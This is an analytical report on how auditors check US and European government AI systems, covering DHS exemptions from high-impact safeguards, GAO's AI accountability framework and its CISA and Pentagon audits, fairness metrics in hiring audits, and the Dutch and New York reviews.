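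The April deadline had not yet passed, so the entry doesn't prove that ICE missed it. But under M-25-21, agencies must also complete an impact assessment before they deploy high-impact AI. MeriTalk reports that legislators had asked ICE whether it tested the app before deployment. According to the entry, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the underlying models, which belong to CBP. An auditor would have to ask CBP for evidence that the models work.

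ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, is one of the 46 exempted uses. Palantir supplies it, and ICE has used it since June 2025 to find people for immigration enforcement. According to its inventory entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, language models extract addresses from hard-to-read records such as warrants and rap sheets. Officers then decide which leads to act on. DHS gives three reasons for the exemption: the AI outputs only addresses in a standard format, officers validate them before acting, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

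Other accounts describe a larger role for ELITE. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media, which had seen internal ICE materials. The materials describe a tool that maps potential deportation targets, compiles a dossier on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. Later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many such people live.

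Both accounts may be true. M-25-21 covers only the functions that rely on AI, so DHS could be describing the address extraction while the officers describe the rest of ELITE. The map might simply display database records, but the public record doesn't show how ELITE calculates its confidence score. If a model trained on data produces the score, the entry leaves out an AI output that could determine which door officers knock on.

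### Is an officer's review enough?

DHS justifies most of the 46 exemptions in a similar way, by saying that the AI only supports a decision. With human review as the reason, the argument runs:

1. An officer reviews the AI's output before acting.
2. An output that an officer reviews is not a principal basis for the action.
3. The use is therefore not high-impact, and the safeguards do not apply.

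If the output isn't a principal basis for the decision, the use is not high-impact under OMB's definition. But the claim that review prevents an output from being a principal basis is weak. Vought writes that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so review alone can't justify an exemption. A footnote gives DHS some support, because it allows for AI that forms part of a high-impact decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. The agency still has to show how little the output contributes. The phrase is also "*a* principal basis", so an output can qualify alongside other evidence, including the full investigation that DHS points to.

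DHS labels Mobile Fortify high-impact even though officers also see its possible matches before they act. A better reason for treating the two tools differently is that a face match can settle who someone is, while officers use an address only to decide where to look. That reason fits OMB's test, which is about what the output contributes to the decision.

It is unknown whether officers review ELITE's leads carefully. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that the public record lacks information on the tool's accuracy, how ICE trains its users and what safeguards exist for human review. An officer who reads the address in the original warrant has used the AI mainly to save time, while one who drives to the first address on the list has relied on it.

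People often defer to a machine even when they could check it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those participants did worse at monitoring than people without the aid. They followed wrong advice that reliable instruments contradicted, and they missed events the aid had not flagged. This is a good reason not to assume that human review makes a decision independent of the machine, although the experiment can't show how often ICE officers defer to ELITE.

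Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that people can't act independently of an AI output once they have seen it. That claim is too broad, because it would make almost every AI tool a principal basis for some decision. A reviewer who checks the original record can also reject a wrong address given by an AI tool.

Froude is more convincing about the cases officers never see. DHS's surveillance towers alert border agents when they detect what is probably a person, and DHS considers them not high-impact because they only send alerts. But agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. Suppose 100 people cross and the towers detect 60. Agents can review the alerts and dismiss any false ones, but nobody reviews the 40 missed crossings, even if one of those people needs rescue.

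The same problem can arise in office work. ICE's tip line uses a language model to summarize incoming tips and help analysts find urgent ones sooner, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. If the model misses a threat in a long message, an analyst may not read that message until much later. DHS did not presume this use was high-impact and labels it not high-impact. M-25-21's section on risk includes AI that merely informs a decision or "silently declines to take an action", but that section does not widen the definition of high-impact AI.

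Relying on human review to avoid the high-impact label is also somewhat circular. Human oversight is one of the seven safeguards required for high-impact uses, and so are the training and testing that would show whether it works. An agency that cites human review to justify an exemption no longer has to show that the review is effective.

DHS can fairly argue that if any influence on an officer made a use high-impact, agencies would have to assess nearly every search tool they own and would have less time to assess face recognition. Its exemption for ELITE would be reasonable if the published description were complete, since an officer can easily check an address against a warrant. But if ICE uses ELITE's AI output to choose which neighborhoods to search, that output is a principal basis for where officers go, and the exemption is hard to defend.

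The "supporting role" argument can extend even to hiring. In August 2026, the government's human resources agency said AI that supports evaluating job applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening, and ICE had labeled its own résumé-scoring tool high-impact. A manager who reads only the top-scoring applications makes the final choice without considering the other applicants.

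### What changed after the deadline

Some agencies changed the labels or status of their AI around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy relabeled two Copilot assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. An office assistant may have been mislabeled to begin with, and OMB requires agencies to stop non-compliant uses, so these changes don't prove evasion.

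DHS did not post its update until July. The department filled in most of the missing safeguard fields, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several changes that were difficult to explain:

| Use | Change | Reason given | Safeguard fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity service for travelers | High-impact to not high-impact | None | Erased, though CBP had filled them in |
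| Visa database with face recognition | High-impact to not high-impact | It only serves as an advanced search | Not reported |
| ICE's license plate tool | Deployed to pilot | None | Erased; all had read "in-progress" |
| Airport security agency's "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact | None | Filled in, with appeals "not applicable" |

A published reason is useful even when it is weak, because readers can challenge it. Immigration officers use the visa database to look for fraud in visa applications, and a reader can object to the published reason on the grounds that a search determines which records an officer sees. CBP gave no reason for its downgrade, so readers have none to challenge. Unless CBP published its reasons elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold them, it did not meet OMB's requirement to explain such decisions. Erasing the fields also removed the public record of what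 CBP had done to make the service safe.

The license plate tool had been operational since September 2025, about ten months before DHS changed its status back to pilot. It could qualify for the exemption if ICE had cut back its use and the chief AI officer had certified it, but DHS gave no justification for the change in the inventory. The new status also doesn't show whether ICE complied between April and July.

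ICE also retired two high-impact tools, the résumé scorer and Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It is unclear whether missing safeguards contributed to either decision. More generally, DHS may have finished its safeguards by April and published them late, or it may have kept using tools that it should have stopped using. An auditor can ask for dated test reports and signed assessments, which would show what happened.

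### A broader power to waive the rules

In October 2026, DHS released a new AI directive that had taken effect the month before. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), the directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on particular uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the officer can grant these waivers for an unlimited time, without outside scrutiny from privacy or civil rights staff and without telling Congress or the public.

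The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. M-25-21 is such a policy, so the officer should still have to give written reasons and report to OMB before exempting a high-impact use from one of the seven safeguards. The new power to grant waivers matters more for rules that DHS set for itself, such as its bans.

Agencies have so far had little need for formal waivers. FedScoop found very few in April 2026, including one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had labeled not high-impact. A decision that a use is not high-impact removes all seven safeguards, and agencies do not have to certify it again each year. An auditor who counted only waivers would have missed all 46 uses that DHS exempted in January.

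### How an auditor can check the label

The Agriculture Department's inspector general picked eight high-stakes uses by applying OMB's definition to the inventory descriptions, rather than relying on the department's labels. It looked for outputs likely to affect civil rights or privacy, access to government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. For these eight uses, the inspector general found that the responsible office "had not performed or documented its reviews".

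That wording does not make clear whether officials skipped the reviews or only failed to keep records. The inspectors concluded only that the department could not show how it had decided whether the eight uses were high-impact, not that they were. The department agreed to require an impact assessment template for every AI use, with a deadline of September 30, 2026. This is better than reviewing only the eight, because other uses may also lack a review.

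An auditor who checks only the uses an agency has labeled high-impact will miss any that the agency wrongly left unlabeled. In January 2026, DHS had 205 active uses, 51 of them labeled high-impact. If all 51 had met the safeguards, the auditor could have reported full compliance without learning anything about the other 154. If one in ten of those deserved the label, about 15 high-impact uses would have escaped the requirements. An agency can also raise its compliance rate by relabeling uses. If 40 of the 51 complied, the rate would be 78%, but downgrading the other 11 would raise it to 100% without making any of them safer.

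Checking that every field is filled in doesn't solve this either, because an entry can have a complete justification and still have the wrong label. A better check would draw uses from all three groups, with extra attention to the exempted ones, and have the auditor classify each use before seeing the agency's answer. This check depends on a reasonably complete list, since the 66 uses that DHS had earlier left out of its reports would not be in any of the groups.

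The auditor also needs more than the agency's description. ELITE's entry makes it look like a tool for tidying up addresses, but the user guide, the training materials and interviews with officers would show what ICE does with it. The agency can keep its label even if the auditor disagrees, as the Small Business Administration did with its fraud pilot. People affected by the tool may have no way to contest the label either. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can challenge the decision on ELITE.

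## How auditors assess the management of AI

An agency can list an AI tool, label it correctly and still manage it badly. For example, nobody may have checked the tool's data, decided how many errors are acceptable or taken responsibility for fixing them. Auditors look for these weaknesses mainly by reading documents and interviewing staff. GAO's guide to this work is its 2021 accountability framework, which it wrote for agencies as well as auditors. Auditors can use good practice as a criterion, so they can apply the framework even though it isn't law.

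### GAO's accountability framework

GAO developed the framework between February 2020 and June 2021. It conducted 34 interviews, reviewed 68 publications and held a two-day forum with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits. GAO included a key practice only if two or more independent sources had stressed its importance for putting AI into use. The forum's participants then commented on the draft.

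This method shows what experts agreed on, but not whether agencies that follow the practices have fewer failures. The participants' review was also a weaker check than an outside review would have been, because they were reviewing some of their own ideas.

The framework has 31 key practices under four principles:

| Principle | Aim | Key practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Establish processes to manage and oversee AI | 9 | Set clear goals, define roles, recruit skilled staff |
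| Data | Use good-quality, reliable and representative data | 8 | Record sources, assess reliability, look for bias |
| Performance | Produce results that fit the program's objectives | 9 | Define metrics, test the system, plan human supervision |
| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | 5 | Watch for changes in the data, record corrections |

Each practice comes with questions to ask and audit procedures, which usually list the documents to collect, what to look for in them and whom to interview. According to INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, this lets non-experts ask the right questions. That is useful because, as forum participants told GAO, many auditors understand security and compliance but not algorithms.

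The framework does not specify a "level of acceptable performance", because that depends on the use. An error rate that is fine for sorting office mail could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. An auditor has to take the performance target from another source, such as a law or the agency's own objectives.

### From a practice to the evidence

One practice under the data principle is to assess the reliability of the data used to develop a model. The auditor asks whether the data are accurate, complete and valid, whether they represent the people the system serves, and what the agency has done to improve them.

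To answer these questions, the auditor collects the agency's own reliability assessments, records of where the data came from, and samples of the training data. The auditor then checks the samples and analyzes them statistically to verify the agency's assessments. Finally, the auditor interviews the staff who manage the data and others such as lawyers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates.

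Suppose an agency has trained a tool to find people's names in documents, and its assessment describes the training data as representative. A fifth of the people in the documents have two surnames. If the data were representative, a random sample of 500 names from it should include about 100 with two surnames, give or take 20. If the sample has only ten, chance can't explain the shortfall and the agency's assessment is wrong. The auditor would still have to test the tool's outputs to find out whether it misses these names.

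An auditor who stopped after collecting the assessment would have learned only that the agency had written one. So two audits can apply the same practice and produce evidence of very different strength.

### A detector for personal information

In February 2024, GAO applied the framework to a tool at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Outside organizations send CISA information about cyber threats, and some of it contains personal details. The tool, Automated PII Detection, looks for those details so that CISA does not share them unnecessarily. It was the only cybersecurity entry in the department's inventory that was actually AI.

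GAO selected 11 of the 31 practices because they covered all four principles, suited the early stages of AI adoption and were highly relevant to this tool. The department had fully implemented four, partly implemented five and not implemented two. For the two it had not implemented, officials said the department had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the detector or assessed whether the data were reliable.

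This is a serious gap, because a detector developed with poor examples may miss personal details that look different from those examples. But GAO's finding doesn't establish that the detector did miss any. The result of four out of 11 also doesn't measure how safe the tool was, because the practices are not equally important and GAO left 20 of them out of the assessment.

### Closing recommendations with documents

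GAO made eight recommendations, one about the inventory and seven about the detector. The department agreed with all eight, and GAO has since closed them all as implemented:

| What GAO recommended | What the department produced | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the accuracy of inventory entries | Guidance on an expanded review | October 2024 |
| Measure progress toward the detector's goals | Metrics and a dashboard | September 2024 |
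| Define roles and authority | A document listing responsibilities | January 2025 |
| Document the sources of development data | A design and specifications document | January 2025 |
| Assess and document data reliability | An assessment report | January 2025 |
| Document how staff optimize the detector | Standard procedures | December 2024 |
| Document testing methods and limitations | Standard procedures | October 2024 |
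| Set procedures and frequencies for monitoring | A monitoring plan | December 2024 |

Most of these closures are fair given what GAO asked for. If GAO recommends that an agency document its testing methods, a document describing them satisfies the recommendation. The closures show that CISA now has goals, assigned roles and written procedures, which its staff can follow and a later auditor can check. They do not show whether staff follow the procedures or how well the detector works.

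The two closures on data are harder to accept. GAO had asked for the sources of the data used to develop the detector. GAO says the design document traces how outside partners submit threat data in a format the detector can read. That covers the data the detector processes in operation, but not necessarily the data its developers used to build it. The document may cover both, but GAO's explanation for the closure does not establish this.

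GAO had also asked CISA to assess the reliability of the data used to improve the detector. The resulting report evaluated the detector's output, using measures such as the rate of false detections and the time between detecting personal information and sending out the threat data, but a fast system can still have unreliable data. CISA's statement that it regularly tests the detector on samples with various name and number formats is more relevant, but GAO's explanation includes no results from those tests.

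A detector can have a low rate of false detections and still miss many of the reports it should flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 threat reports contain personal information. The detector flags 60 reports, 57 of them correctly, so only 5% of its detections are false. Yet it has missed 43 of the 100 reports that contain personal information. Human reviewers might catch some of those, but only if they also read reports that the detector did not flag.

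The number of detections, another of CISA's metrics, depends on how much data arrives. The Washington Times (2024) reported an inspector general's finding that CISA's sharing of threat indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, after a key federal agency stopped contributing. A similar fall today would reduce the number of detections even if the detector worked as before.

The future of the service that the detector belongs to also remained unsettled after CISA improved its management of the detector. In September 2025, months after CISA had produced the last of the documents, the DHS inspector general reported in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that CISA had no final plan for continuing the service.

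To check directly, auditors would look for personal information in the threat data CISA has already shared. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, which concerns the information-sharing law with the same initials as the agency, cites separate reviews that examined whether agencies had removed personal information before sharing. That question is closer to what matters to someone named in a threat report.

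GAO has accepted a written process elsewhere too. It had recommended that the Defense Department review its AI strategy regularly, and judged that the department had met the intent of this recommendation because guidance issued in March 2024 described an annual review, which is weaker evidence than a completed review.

### Responsible AI at the Defense Department

The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2021 it set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides policy and guidance, while the military services and defense agencies carry out most of the work.

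In October 2026, GAO reported on how well this was working. Officials thought the department probably had more AI uses than the 378 it had reported, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use:

| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
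|---|---|
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The ten uses are less than 3% of the reported total, and GAO cautions that the results can't be generalized to the rest. The answers are also self-reported, so an office that has identified no operational risks may have a low-risk system or may not have looked for risks. Still, three respondents didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system, which is a management problem in those three cases.

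The evidence about the central office is stronger because it concerns the whole program. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished. These figures show that the department had left much of its own plan unfinished, but not that any particular system is unsafe.

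The department's Responsible AI council also stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during this period that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while building its own oversight structure.

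GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staff shortage and write a charter setting out the council's responsibilities and how often it meets. The department agreed to both recommendations, but they remain open. The charter alone may not do much. The council stopped meeting even though it had been intended as a permanent body since 2021. Officials said it lapsed because of other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, and a charter would not give them more time.

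Participants in GAO's 2020 forum suggested collecting better evidence for such cases: minutes showing that the responsible people meet. GAO could wait for a year of minutes before closing the recommendation. The staffing problem will probably take longer to fix. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The department partially agreed but said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

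### Does good management make a system safe?

Audits of management are useful for safety only if good management tends to produce safe systems. The argument that it does can be set out as follows:

1. An organization that sets goals, checks its data, tests its systems and monitors them will find most serious faults.
2. It will fix the faults it finds or stop using the system.
3. Documents and interviews can show whether the organization really does these things.
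4. A system whose management passes an audit is therefore probably safe.

Careful organizations plausibly find more faults, but how many they find depends on the quality of their tests and on the targets they set. If CISA aimed to detect only 60% of personal information, it could document, test and monitor the detector perfectly and still miss the other 40%. Nothing in GAO's framework would show that 60% was too low, although an auditor might find that the target conflicted with privacy law.

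Organizations can take years to fix a fault after it is found. One forum participant told GAO that their organization took five years to resolve disputes, and another described a seven-year backlog of appeals. Both organizations had a process for correcting mistakes, but it would have been little help to someone who needed a decision quickly.

The auditors' weakest premise is that documents and interviews show what an organization does. The Defense Department had a council on paper, but it wasn't meeting. IRS managers said staff had checked the data for high-impact AI, but four of the five uses had no testing records. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that an activity took place, such as dated test results, instead of the policy that requires it.

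Suppose 20 of an agency's 100 AI systems have a serious fault, and auditors who review only policies and plans pass 90% of the sound systems and 60% of the faulty ones, because the faulty systems have good paperwork. Of the 84 systems that pass, 12 are faulty, so a system that passes still has a 14% chance of a serious fault, compared with 20% before the audit. A failure is more informative, because half of the 16 systems that fail are faulty. If the auditors also examined test results and passed only 20% of the faulty systems, the chance of a fault after a pass would fall to about 5%.

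Critics of management audits can point to systems that fail despite accurate records. GAO's framework describes a model that helped choose US patients for extra care. Its developers used past health spending as a measure of need, but spending tended to be lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. The model therefore gave Black patients risk scores that were too low, and it would have done so even if the spending records were complete, accurate and fully documented.

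Defenders can reply that nobody could have discovered the problem without records. Researchers needed patients' scores, health and race to compare the groups. A forum participant similarly said that some organizations claim to care about gender discrimination but deliberately record nothing about gender, so they cannot test for it. To reproduce a decision, auditors also need to know which version of a model made it, and with what data and settings.

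The reply is right that records are necessary, but it doesn't show that they are enough. It supports requiring agencies to keep records and then using them to test the system. GAO could ask for results from the start in its recommendations. For the detector, it could have asked CISA to report what share of known personal details the tool missed and explain why that share was acceptable. This would take more work from both agencies, so it makes most sense for systems whose errors can seriously harm people.

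### Generative AI and agents

GAO does not appear to have revised the framework to cover generative AI or AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. GAO still offered the 2021 edition on its website in mid-2026, and its August strategy for its own use of AI refers to that edition (GAO, 2026). GAO also presented the same framework to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had reported difficulty acquiring generative AI tools.

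One argument for leaving the framework unchanged is that clear goals, reliable data, testing and monitoring matter as much for a chatbot as for a fraud model. The framework even discusses Mayhem, the winner of a 2016 government cybersecurity contest, which found and repaired software flaws on its own, without human approval.

Some of the practices are harder to apply to newer systems. An agency that buys a general-purpose model may be unable to document its training data because the vendor won't disclose it. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies weren't transparent about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. The framework advises agencies to secure access to data and models in their contracts. Its lead author, Taka Ariga, told FedScoop in 2021 that it would be "detrimental long term" if vendors could use intellectual property to shield their systems from audit.

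The framework also calls for reproducible performance metrics, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If it answers wrongly two times in ten, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The auditor would have to repeat each question and measure how often the answer is wrong.

The main difficulty with agents is supervision. The framework describes three arrangements: a person makes each final decision, a person watches and can take over, or the system acts with no human override. An agent may ask permission before sending an email but not before searching files or changing a record, so no single arrangement describes it. None of the 31 practices specifically covers which accounts and tools an agent can use, although an auditor could ask about them under the practices on authority and security. GAO could fix this by adding a supplement with new questions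 and procedures, without changing the four principles.

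## How auditors test the AI system itself

A system test is an audit step that examines an AI model, its data or its outputs, not only documents about them. For example, auditors could run CISA's detector on threat reports with known personal details and count the details it misses. Public auditors have written a guide to such tests, but most of their published work on AI doesn't include running a model.

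### The five-country audit catalogue

The audit offices of Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Germany and the UK wrote a white paper on auditing machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. They drew on earlier audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings, according to a summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Their paper lists risks and suggested tests, and a separate tool turns these into a questionnaire for a particular audit.

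The UK's National Audit Office describes three main sources of risk. Developers often concentrate on improving one measure of performance and neglect legal requirements, transparency and fairness. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, for example, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate but catches no fraud. The officials who will use a model may also fail to tell its developers what they need. And public bodies that lack their own experts may buy a model without knowing how to maintain it or keep it lawful.

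Some of the checks need no technical knowledge. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom suggests asking whether the agency has a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. The tests in the table, which do require technical knowledge, come from the catalogue and from the *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, based partly on the catalogue.

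| Test | What the auditor does | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | Compares the training data with the people the system serves; looks for cases that appear in both training and test data | Both datasets | Reveals a weakness but not its effect |
| Rerun | Runs the agency's model again and compares the results with those the agency reported | Code, data, settings and the exact model version | Can faithfully reproduce a bad model |
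| Rival model | Trains a different model on the same data and compares performance | Training and test data | Both models may share the data's faults |
| Error rates by group | Counts wrong decisions in each group | Past decisions, correct answers and group membership | Depends on the "correct" answers being right |
| Changed input | Alters one characteristic and looks for a change in the output | Permission to query the model | Other inputs may carry the same information |

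The data check can expose an inflated test result. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 cases, but 400 of them were also in the training data. If the model has memorized those 400 and gets 70% of the other 600 right, it scores 820 out of 1,000, or 82%, but it would score only 70% on new cases.

With what researchers call black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, which allows more tests but isn't enough for all of them. An auditor can compare error rates without access to the model if the agency has kept good records of its decisions. Without those records, the auditor can't tell which past decisions were wrong, even with complete access to the code.

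### Two measures of fairness that disagree

Fairness has several exact definitions, and a system can satisfy one while violating another. A common measure is the impact ratio, which appears in the audits that employers must obtain under New York City's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), a law on hiring algorithms. A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, and

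impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

A ratio of 1 means that the rates are equal. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Suppose a tool chooses which applicants to interview. To test it, a panel assesses all 200 applicants without seeing the tool's choices:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
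| Qualified, according to the panel | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 4 | 7 |
| Total selected | 52 | 31 |

The tool selected 52% of group A and 31% of group B. The impact ratio for group B is therefore 31/52, or about 0.60, well below 0.8.

The miss rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, leads to the opposite conclusion. The tool rejected 12 of the 60 qualified applicants in group A and 6 of the 30 in group B, which is 20% in both. It also selected 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group, so equally qualified people had the same chance of an interview whichever group they belonged to.

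Suppose the employer then switches to a tool that selects 40 people from each group. All 40 from group A are qualified, but only 28 of the 40 from group B are. The impact ratio is now a perfect 1, but the miss rate is 33% for group A and 7% for group B.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants selected and *f* the share of unqualified applicants selected. Then

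selection rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴮ) × (*t* − *f*). For the original tool, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the gap between 52% and 31%. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if *t* equals *f*, which means the tool is as likely to select an unqualified person as a qualified one.

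The better measure depends on how much the auditor trusts the panel. If its members undervalue the experience that people in group B tend to have, equal miss rates only show that the tool reproduces their bias, but the impact ratio would still reveal the gap. If the panel is right, an auditor who relies on the impact ratio would attribute to the tool a difference that existed before anyone applied. An auditor can reasonably use the impact ratio to flag a possible problem and the miss rate to investigate it.

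The impact ratio is also much easier to obtain because it requires only counts. Measuring the miss rate requires someone to assess the rejected applicants, and employers rarely learn how those people would have performed. Small groups also make the measured miss rate uncertain. With six misses among 30 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%, so the groups' true rates could differ even though both measured rates are 20%.

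Riksrevisjonen compares misclassifications between groups, such as how many women and men a system wrongly selects for a check, because the comparison is easy to calculate and to relate to the law. It acknowledges that a system often can't satisfy every definition of fairness. It also says that leaving characteristics such as gender out of a system's inputs doesn't by itself make it fair. A model can infer gender from vocational education, for example. This also makes the changed-input test harder to interpret, because if an auditor changes an applicant's gender but not their training, the model may still treat the person as before.

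### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) applied its own 2021 framework to nine algorithms that government bodies were using. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report, explains that the auditors chose algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of improper use, so the results can't be generalized to the whole government. For each algorithm, they answered the framework's questions and scored the risk that remained after the organization's precautions. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any important element.

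| What the algorithm does | Met the requirements? | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Yes | |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Yes | |
| Assesses housing benefit, state pensions or COVID-19 business support (three algorithms) | No | Weak IT controls, especially over who had access |
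| Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Outsourced without clear terms; no privacy assessment |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Outsourced without documented controls |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | No bias check or privacy assessment |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and both complex ones, used for passport photos and crime prediction, failed. Two complex systems are too few to show that complexity caused the failures, especially since four simple ones also failed.

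A pass meant the organization had taken suitable precautions. For example, the agency that sends traffic fines had a written agreement on the quality of the vehicle data and regularly monitored performance. These precautions are good evidence of control, but they do not measure how many fines go to the wrong person.

The findings on bias have the same limit. Most of the organizations had not checked for it, so the auditors could not rule it out. They did not investigate further whether the police algorithm's selection criteria were discriminatory. The court therefore established that a test was missing, but it did not perform the test or find discrimination.

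One useful check in the audit is to compare the cases that enter a system with those that come out, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. If 10,000 people apply and the system produces 9,990 decisions, ten applications are unaccounted for. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that organizations often relied on error messages instead and assumed that no message meant no error.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the state secretary for digitization took immediate action and planned to work with the organizations on their shortcomings. But the court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. The police also disputed the auditors' use of the EU's general data protection law to judge their lack of a privacy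 assessment. They argued that a separate law governed their data and did not require an assessment for the audited system.

Switching an algorithm off can also have drawbacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes how the Social Insurance Bank stopped using a tool for detecting misuse of personal care budgets. Staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. To judge whether stopping was worthwhile, an auditor would need to know how many of the tool's warnings had been right.

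Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, later used a similar set of questions on four AI systems, three built in-house and one for medical diagnosis. It rated each answer low, medium or high, counted these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and calculated a percentage for each ethical principle, which it calls an "activity level". Only one of the six questions on equal treatment asks whether the data and model cause discrimination. A system could rate low on that question and high on the other five, and still score 83% for equal treatment.

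### New York's recheck of its hiring law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the work of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's hiring-algorithm law. The department's commissioner explained in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* (Mayuga, 2025) that employers may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must make information about the audit public.

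The Comptroller's staff reassessed the 32 published bias audits that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's account, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller had not established that these were violations, and one employer's audit may have several problems, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 audits fell short. But the difference is too large to dismiss. A plausible explanation is that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

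The auditors also tested how the department receives complaints. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but if most complaints never reached it, a low number could not show that employers were obeying the law.

The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Employers risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

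The recheck is strong evidence about the department's reviews because both sides examined the same material, but it is much weaker evidence about the hiring tools because the Comptroller reviewed published audits and did not run the tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that these audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. An audit could therefore show no problems with a tool that unfairly rejected older applicants.

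The 32 audits also exclude employers that published nothing. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that believes it does none of these things has no audit to publish. Somebody would have to examine how staff use the tool to check this, as with agencies that deny an AI output is a principal basis for a decision.

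### Why auditors rarely run the model

The need for system tests is growing. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint publication by European audit offices, describes governments moving from pilots to full-scale use. Yet the main US federal audits of 2025 and 2026 relied on inventories, documents, surveys and interviews, and New York's auditors again reviewed documents.

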